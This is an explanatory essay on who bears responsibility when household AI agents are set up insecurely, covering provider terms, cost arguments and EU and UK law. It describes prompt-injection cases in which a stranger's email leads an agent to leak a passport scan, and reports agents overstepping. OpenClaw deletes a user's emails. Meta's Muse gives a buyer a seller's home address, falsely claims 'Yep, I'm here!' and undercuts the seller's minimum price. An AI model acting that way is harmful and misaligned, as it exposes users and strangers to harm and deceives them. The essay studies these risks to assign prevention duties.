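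Brigham and colleagues built Janus to compare the many ways of combining these designs. They used it to test six permission assistants that involve the user to different degrees, each in three scenarios with three simulated users. Input from the user could significantly improve privacy and security, and help from a model could reduce the user's mental effort, but no assistant was best in every situation. With simulated users, researchers can test many designs without recruiting participants, and can check how permission fatigue affects each one. These tests cannot show whether the person with the inbox and the household documents would understand the questions, so providers would still need to try the better designs with real people.

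## Who should be responsible when a user's setup is insecure

Users will sometimes make a bad choice even when a permission question is well designed. Suppose a household sets its agent's tool for sending email to "Always allow". A stranger then sends an email containing instructions for the agent, and the agent follows them and sends the stranger a passport scan. "Who is responsible?" can mean several things in this case.

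| Kind of responsibility | Question | The passport scan |
|---|---|---|
| Causing the harm | Whose actions led to it? | The attacker wrote the instruction, the household allowed sending, and the provider built an agent that obeyed |
| Being to blame | Who did less than others could fairly expect? | The attacker, and perhaps the household or the provider, depending on what each knew and could have done |
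| Being legally liable | Who must pay compensation or a fine? | It depends on the country, the contract and the kind of loss |
| Having the task of prevention | Whose job is it to stop this from happening? | Ideally, whoever can do it well at a reasonable cost |

In *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the story of a ship's captain to distinguish similar meanings of "responsibility". The captain is responsible for the passengers' safety as soon as the ship sails, before anything has gone wrong. A storm can be responsible for the loss of the ship in the sense that it caused the loss, even though it can't be blamed.

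The household's setting helped cause the leak, but that doesn't mean the household was careless or that preventing the next leak should be its job. Likewise, a provider can have the job of preventing attacks without being to blame for every one that succeeds.

### What providers tell users

In its safety guidance for Cowork, Anthropic tells users that they "remain responsible for all actions taken by Claude" on their behalf. These include messages, purchases, data that Claude reads or changes, and anything it does by controlling the screen. They also include scheduled tasks, although Anthropic says on the same page that users can't monitor these in real time when they are away. It advises users to keep such tasks harmless, for example by scheduling summaries instead of payments, and to check the results after each run.

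Google has a similar rule for auto browse, a Chrome feature in which its Gemini model carries out tasks on websites. *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* says that users are responsible for Gemini's actions, "including mistakes and unexpected results like purchases". One of the mistakes Google lists is completing a purchase without the user's permission, so users are responsible even for purchases they never approved. Chrome has safeguards against this, such as asking the user to take over to pay, but Google calls monitoring by the user the most important protection and says its safeguards aren't meant to replace it.

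OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated in November, make users responsible for what its always-on agents, called dots, do and share. Users must give the agents clear instructions, set appropriate limits and review their actions. They use connected apps at their own risk. OpenAI tells them, in capital letters, not to enable an app unless they know and trust the underlying service and have reviewed its terms and privacy policy, which would mean reading ten documents for five apps.

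OpenAI promises to cover certain copyright claims against some business customers, but not if they disabled, ignored or failed to use the relevant safety features. The company therefore accepts part of the risk in return for a safe setup. Personal users also have to set up their agents carefully, but their terms include no similar promise.

Other terms of service for AI agents are just as broad. Google's *Gemini Enterprise* terms make business customers "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising agents and for everything the agents do. *Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* reports that users of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Meta acquired, are solely responsible for what their agents do or fail to do.

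OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails, came with a blunter warning. In early 2026, its developers told new users during setup that a bad prompt could trick the agent into doing something unsafe. They told anyone not comfortable with basic security and access control not to run it, and to ask someone experienced for help before turning on its tools. OpenClaw's licence provides the software "as is" and disclaims liability for damage.

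That warning at least tells people without technical knowledge that the product may not be for them. Commercial providers want those people as customers. Meta says in *Introducing Muse* (2026) that anyone can use its personal agent "out of the box, no technical experience required".

The responsibility clauses have a reasonable purpose. A user who tells an agent to send an insulting letter shouldn't be able to blame the software company for it. But the clauses apply equally to letters the user never wanted to send.

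### Willison's objection and the cost of being careful

When Cowork appeared in January 2026, Anthropic told users to monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection. In *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent*, Willison (2026) objected that it was not fair to ask this of "regular non-programmer users". The advice was still on Anthropic's help page in October.

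Willison called Anthropic's warnings about the danger honest, because no company can guarantee that a future attack won't get past its defences. He also praised Cowork for running in a sandbox that users don't have to set up or even understand. But he objected to leaving part of the work to users, because the sandbox works for everyone, while the advice about suspicious actions works only for people who can recognise them. Willison can recognise them, but he admitted that he habitually ran Claude Code with its permission checks off.

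Security researchers made a similar complaint about passwords long before AI agents existed. For *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), Anne Adams and Martina Angela Sasse collected 139 questionnaires and interviewed 30 people at two companies. About half of the questionnaire respondents wrote their passwords down. Adams and Sasse found that people had too many passwords to remember, had to change them often, and rarely heard why the rules mattered, though security departments tended to blame carelessness.

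The study is about passwords at work, where an employer can train people and change the system, so it applies only loosely to a household. Adams and Sasse still saw a role for users in security, and wanted organisations to explain the threats and design rules that fit people's work. An agent's provider could likewise explain, when someone connects a mailbox, that a stranger's email can influence the agent.

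Cormac Herley's *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) adds an economic argument. Herley calculated what it would cost if every adult internet user in the United States spent one minute a day checking web addresses to avoid phishing. He assumed 180 million users and valued their time at $14.50 an hour, twice the minimum wage:

180 million × (365/60) hours × $14.50 ≈ $15.9 billion a year

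He estimated that phishing caused about $60 million in losses a year, so following the advice would cost over 200 times as much as the harm it was meant to prevent. People who ignored it were therefore behaving rationally, even if they had never done the calculation.

The same method gives a rough idea of whether monitoring an agent is worthwhile. At Herley's rate, one minute a day costs a user about $88 a year. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, people who saw only a general warning noticed 8.6% of attacks. If noticing an attack always prevented the loss, monitoring would pay for itself only if

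$88 < 0.086 × L

where L is the average yearly loss from attacks without monitoring. L would have to exceed about $1,000 per user. Few households probably face an average loss that high, although nobody has good figures.

This calculation leaves out some reasons for users to be careful. Banks often refund money lost to phishing, which keeps victims' own losses low in Herley's example, but nobody can undo the leak of a medical letter. People may also spend a minute a day checking the quality of an agent's work anyway. The argument is strongest against open-ended advice to watch for anything suspicious, and much weaker against a task like making a backup, which takes little time and protects against many kinds of mistakes.

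### An argument for giving the task to providers

Willison's objection and the research on security advice fit into a longer argument about who should have the task of prevention.

1. It is fair to make someone responsible for preventing a harm only if they can know about the danger, can control what causes it, and can afford the care it requires.
2. People who use AI agents often lack at least one of these.
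3. Providers can often prevent the same harm more cheaply.
4. When one party often cannot prevent a harm and another can do so more cheaply, the second should have the task.
5. Providers should therefore have the task of preventing many of the harms that insecure setups cause.

The first premise is close to an ordinary idea of fairness. We don't blame a tenant for a fire that started in wiring behind the wall, but we might if they had smelled smoke for a week and told nobody. The fourth premise comes from the economics of accidents. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident costs should often fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can avoid them most cheaply.

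The second premise is well supported where it concerns knowledge, since most users don't notice when an agent has started to work against them. It is less obvious where it concerns control, because people can always refuse to connect a mailbox. But once they have connected it, they may have few good options. Michael and Roesner found that commercial agents often made users choose between approving many actions and relying on an automated reviewer they could barely see or control.

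Providers' advantage of scale supports the third premise. If a million people each spend a minute a day watching their agents, they use about six million hours a year, roughly the working time of 3,000 full-time employees. A provider could do a lot of security work with 3,000 people, and every user would benefit from each improvement. A provider also sees attacks on many accounts, while a household might see one and not recognise it.

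This premise doesn't hold for every harm, because the household can supply in seconds some facts that a provider could hardly work out. Under this argument, users should therefore be responsible for the choices that pass the five-condition test in the previous section, and providers for the rest. The argument covers only prevention, so whether a provider should pay when its precautions fail needs a separate argument.

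### Three replies

A provider could reply that users choose what the agent can access and know what they could lose. OpenAI's clause on agents starts with this choice. Veronica Rivera, a security researcher at Georgia Tech, compares using an agent to "handing someone your keys and a to-do list", and she thinks the risk depends on which keys people hand over (Associated Press, published in the Los Angeles Times as *He let Meta's AI agent sell a keyboard*, 2026).

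This is fair when someone connects a bank account, since everybody knows it contains money. But people may not know what else a key gives access to. In the same report, Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto points out that an agent with access to a credit card account can read the whole transaction history within seconds. The user can revoke access later, but the agent will already have seen the history.

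Users and providers may also disagree about what access the user granted. Jason Aten, a columnist at *Inc.* magazine, reported that Muse was monitoring notifications on his Mac, including those from Messages, without his permission. A Meta spokesperson said the feature was "entirely opt-in" and required the user to turn on two separate settings. Apple then announced new controls for the Mac, saying that agents could get broad access without users' "full knowledge and understanding". Apple competes with Meta and has its own reasons to restrict the agent, but its announcement shows that operating system makers can also help prevent unintended access.

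If providers had to pay for every loss, users might stop making backups or start approving anything an agent suggested. Providers might also remove features to protect themselves. Claude in Chrome already blocks purchases under every setting, though a person who can't use a mouse may need an agent to make them.

Providers can become careless too if their customers bear the losses. In *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), the security engineer Ross Anderson compared how countries dealt with disputed withdrawals from cash machines. In the United States, the bank had to show that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and Anderson argued that this made banks lazy about security. American banks spent less on security and suffered less fraud. The countries differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove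 that liability made the difference.

A rule could also split losses between providers and users. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50, which gives cardholders a small reason to be careful without exposing them to large losses. For agents, the provider could cover losses under its recommended settings, while users who turned off a protection after a clear warning would bear more of the loss. This resembles OpenAI's arrangement with business customers. Providers would then have a reason to recommend settings that work, although they might also recommend settings so strict that almost nobody would keep them.

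The reply about free software is the hardest to answer, because volunteers who give away a program have no income from it to compensate users with. If they had to pay for every deleted inbox, many would stop publishing. A warning as direct as OpenClaw's also reduces the harm from users wrongly believing the program is safe. Even a specialist like Yue lost control of her inbox, so a warning can't prevent every accident, but it helps users make a better-informed choice.

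Free software can still have safe defaults. A volunteer can make an agent start with read-only access almost as easily as with full access. A business is often involved too, such as a company that sells access to the model or hosts the agent for a fee. That company could have duties of its own, at no expense to the volunteers.

### Three insecure setups

The argument and the replies give different results for different users.

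A user can switch Cowork to Skip. Anthropic warns that nothing checks Claude's actions in this mode, although the deletion prompt remains. The reply that the user chose this setup is strong here, because the user removed a protection that worked and the warning was plain.

How much protection a user loses by switching to Skip depends on the mode they were using before. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, automated review stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. If the same is true of Cowork, a user leaving Auto would lose a strong check, compared with a rather weak one for a user leaving Manual. Many people would probably guess the opposite, since approving each action yourself feels safer. It seems fair to blame a user who knew how much Auto catches and still chose Skip for a sensitive inbox. If the user was only tired of prompts, the provider should have offered Auto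 when they went to select Skip.

Someone who follows the defaults has a much better defence. They might connect their mailbox, leave the new default of Auto on, and have a document leaked when a planted instruction gets past the automated check. Anthropic could point out that it recommends manual approval for sensitive accounts, but judging by the same experiment, the user would probably have approved the dangerous action anyway. Anthropic should be responsible for preventing the leak because it chose the default and knows far more about how often it fails. Yet its responsibility clause doesn't distinguish between this user and the one who chose Skip.

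Matt Robb's case lies between these. Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, let Muse sell a computer keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace in late September 2026, as an experiment. Within a day, Muse had accepted an offer and given the buyer Robb's home address. When the buyer arrived late in the evening, Muse told him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, according to the Los Angeles Times. Robb was not there and knew nothing about the deal.

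TechRadar's *'You gotta never do that again'* reports that the buyer drove for half an hour, waited, and then left angry. Nobody was hurt. Robb said he was lucky to live in an apartment building with security.

TechRadar reported that the address was shared without Robb's permission. According to a later Associated Press report, Robb learned that the disclosure resulted from "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first let Muse into his Marketplace profile, which contained his pickup address. He had thought Muse would check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, whatever he had allowed.

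Robb was arguably partly responsible. He chose the permission, he had entered the address himself, and sellers normally tell buyers where to collect an item. As a technology reviewer, he was also better prepared than most users.

The case against Meta is stronger. Meta had told the public that Muse checks with people before sensitive actions "like sending an email or making a purchase". Someone who read that could reasonably expect Muse to ask before giving a stranger their address. Meta built the agent and runs the marketplace where the address was stored, so it could easily have added that check for every seller. And no permission explains the message saying that Robb was at home, which Muse had no way to know.

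At the launch of Muse, Meta's executives pointed to the risk of approval fatigue, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), so Meta designed Muse to ask about more sensitive actions and let authorised, lower-risk tasks proceed. This is sensible, but it makes Meta responsible for deciding what counts as sensitive. Sharing a home address should count, because the user can't undo it once a stranger has seen the address.

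Muse also appeared to suggest that Robb would accept $100 less than the minimum he had set for another item. Meta acknowledged that error to the Associated Press but did not comment further. Robb told Muse not to agree to a pickup without checking with him, but this was again an instruction to the model and might not have changed any of its permissions. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps.

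Two months after the incident, Meta launched Muse in Britain and gave more detail about permissions. Meta's *Muse Now Available in the UK* (2026) says that purchases need approval every time, that users can choose how long other permissions last, and that "each yes covers only what you approved". Time limits could help someone in Robb's position, but the last assurance would not, because his "yes" apparently did cover the address and he had misunderstood what he was approving. Meta also advises users to check Muse's output, but Robb first heard about the deal after the buyer had come and gone.

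### What the law settles

European law puts most of the duties on companies. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has been in force since August 2024, and its duties apply in stages. Some of them fall on a "deployer", which is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except for a personal, non-professional activity. A household that uses an agent for family mail is therefore not a deployer, but a self-employed plumber who uses one for invoices is.

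This doesn't make the provider liable for the household's losses, because the Act has no general rules on compensation. Most of a deployer's duties concern high-risk systems, which normally wouldn't include an email assistant, and those duties don't apply yet. It is also unclear how to treat an inbox that contains family letters and a few invoices.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, governs compensation for damage caused by defective products. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. In complex cases, a court can presume some of these points.

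Several of the Directive's rules are directly relevant to providers' terms. A manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability under the Directive. According to the recitals, which guide interpretation, a warning can't make a defective product safe. Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, and a provider could hardly claim that it didn't foresee users approving too much. But a court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage. The Directive doesn't specify whether choosing "always allow" counts as fault, which is the question in Robb's case.

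The kind of loss matters as well. The table applies the Directive to four harms an agent could cause a household in the EU.

| Harm | Product Liability Directive | Other possible route |
|---|---|---|
| The agent permanently deletes family photographs | Covers destroyed private data if the product was defective, but sentimental value depends on national law | A claim under the contract |
| The agent emails a passport scan to a stranger | Does not cover a loss of privacy by itself | Data protection law, if a company broke it |
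| The agent spends $500 on something nobody wanted | Does not cover purely financial loss | Contract, consumer or payment law |
| A stranger obtains the address from the agent and injures someone | Could cover the injury if a defect caused it | A claim against the attacker |

The Directive therefore provides the least cover for leaks and unwanted payments, which much of the advice to users is about. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but they must show that a company broke the rules. The company may answer that the user had authorised the disclosure.

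The Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. It therefore treats a volunteer who publishes an agent differently from a company that sells a product based on that agent.

Another European law, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation 2024/2847), deals with prevention. It requires manufacturers to supply products with digital elements in a "secure by default" configuration and to let users reset them to their original state. The law has been in force since December 2024, and manufacturers have had to report actively exploited weaknesses since September 2026, but the requirement for secure defaults applies only from 11 December 2027. The law again largely excludes non-commercial free software, and it may also exclude agents that run entirely on a provider's servers, with no app on the user's device.

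The Act also does not specify what a secure default is for an agent. Manual approval gives users more control, but automated review appears to catch more, based on Anthropic's figures. Regulators will have to decide whether "secure" refers to how much control the user has or how much harm the product prevents.

Official guidance goes further than the law, but it is voluntary. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its partners, tells software makers to take ownership of their customers' security. It suggests replacing "hardening guides", which explain how to make a product safer, with "loosening guides". The product would start out safe, and the guide would explain the risk of each change. For the household, this would mean an agent that starts without permission to send, and a short explanation of what could happen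 if they grant it.

*Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* (2023), published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, its American counterpart and other agencies, applies the same idea to AI. The agencies say that providers should take responsibility for security further down the supply chain because users typically lack the visibility or expertise to understand and address the risks. Ideally, they say, the most secure setting would be the only option. This conflicts with what people want from an agent, since the most secure email setting, for example, would prevent it from sending any messages.

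Courts have said little about agents, but *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is often cited. The airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and awarded Moffatt about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It also saw no reason why he should have checked one part of the airline's website against another.

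The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerns a company's chatbot, not a customer's agent. Its reasoning could also be used against users. If Muse promises a buyer a low price on Robb's behalf, the buyer might argue that Robb is responsible for his agent just as Air Canada was for its chatbot. Robb could reply that he didn't build the agent, never saw the promise, and is an individual rather than an airline. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

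British guidance has the same gap. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an AI agent as they would be for an employee, even if another company designed it. A business that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The comparison suits a business, which can train and supervise its staff, but the CMA doesn't extend it to a person who uses their own agent to buy train tickets.

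Consumer law may also limit the responsibility clauses. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a standard term doesn't bind a consumer if it is contrary to good faith and creates a significant imbalance to the consumer's disadvantage. A court would probably enforce a clause that makes users responsible for messages they asked for, but it is more doubtful that it would enforce one covering purchases they never approved.

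*Innovation opportunities*, from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), proposes layers of protection, starting with the supplier's, followed by an organisation's own controls and then detailed choices for individual users. This is close to the arrangement that follows from the argument for provider responsibility. Organisations remain fully responsible for using personal information properly even as agents become more independent, according to Inside Privacy's summary of the regulator's views, *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*.

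KBY Technologies' *Meta Muse AI Agent UK Launch* (2026) reports that when Muse launched in Britain on 24 November 2026, the ICO said it would act if companies rushed products to market without meaningful controls. The ICO and the CMA also advised users to start with the most limited mode, check what each connection allows, and think about other people's information before sharing it. A household can do most of this. The ICO plans to publish its guidance on agents in spring 2027.
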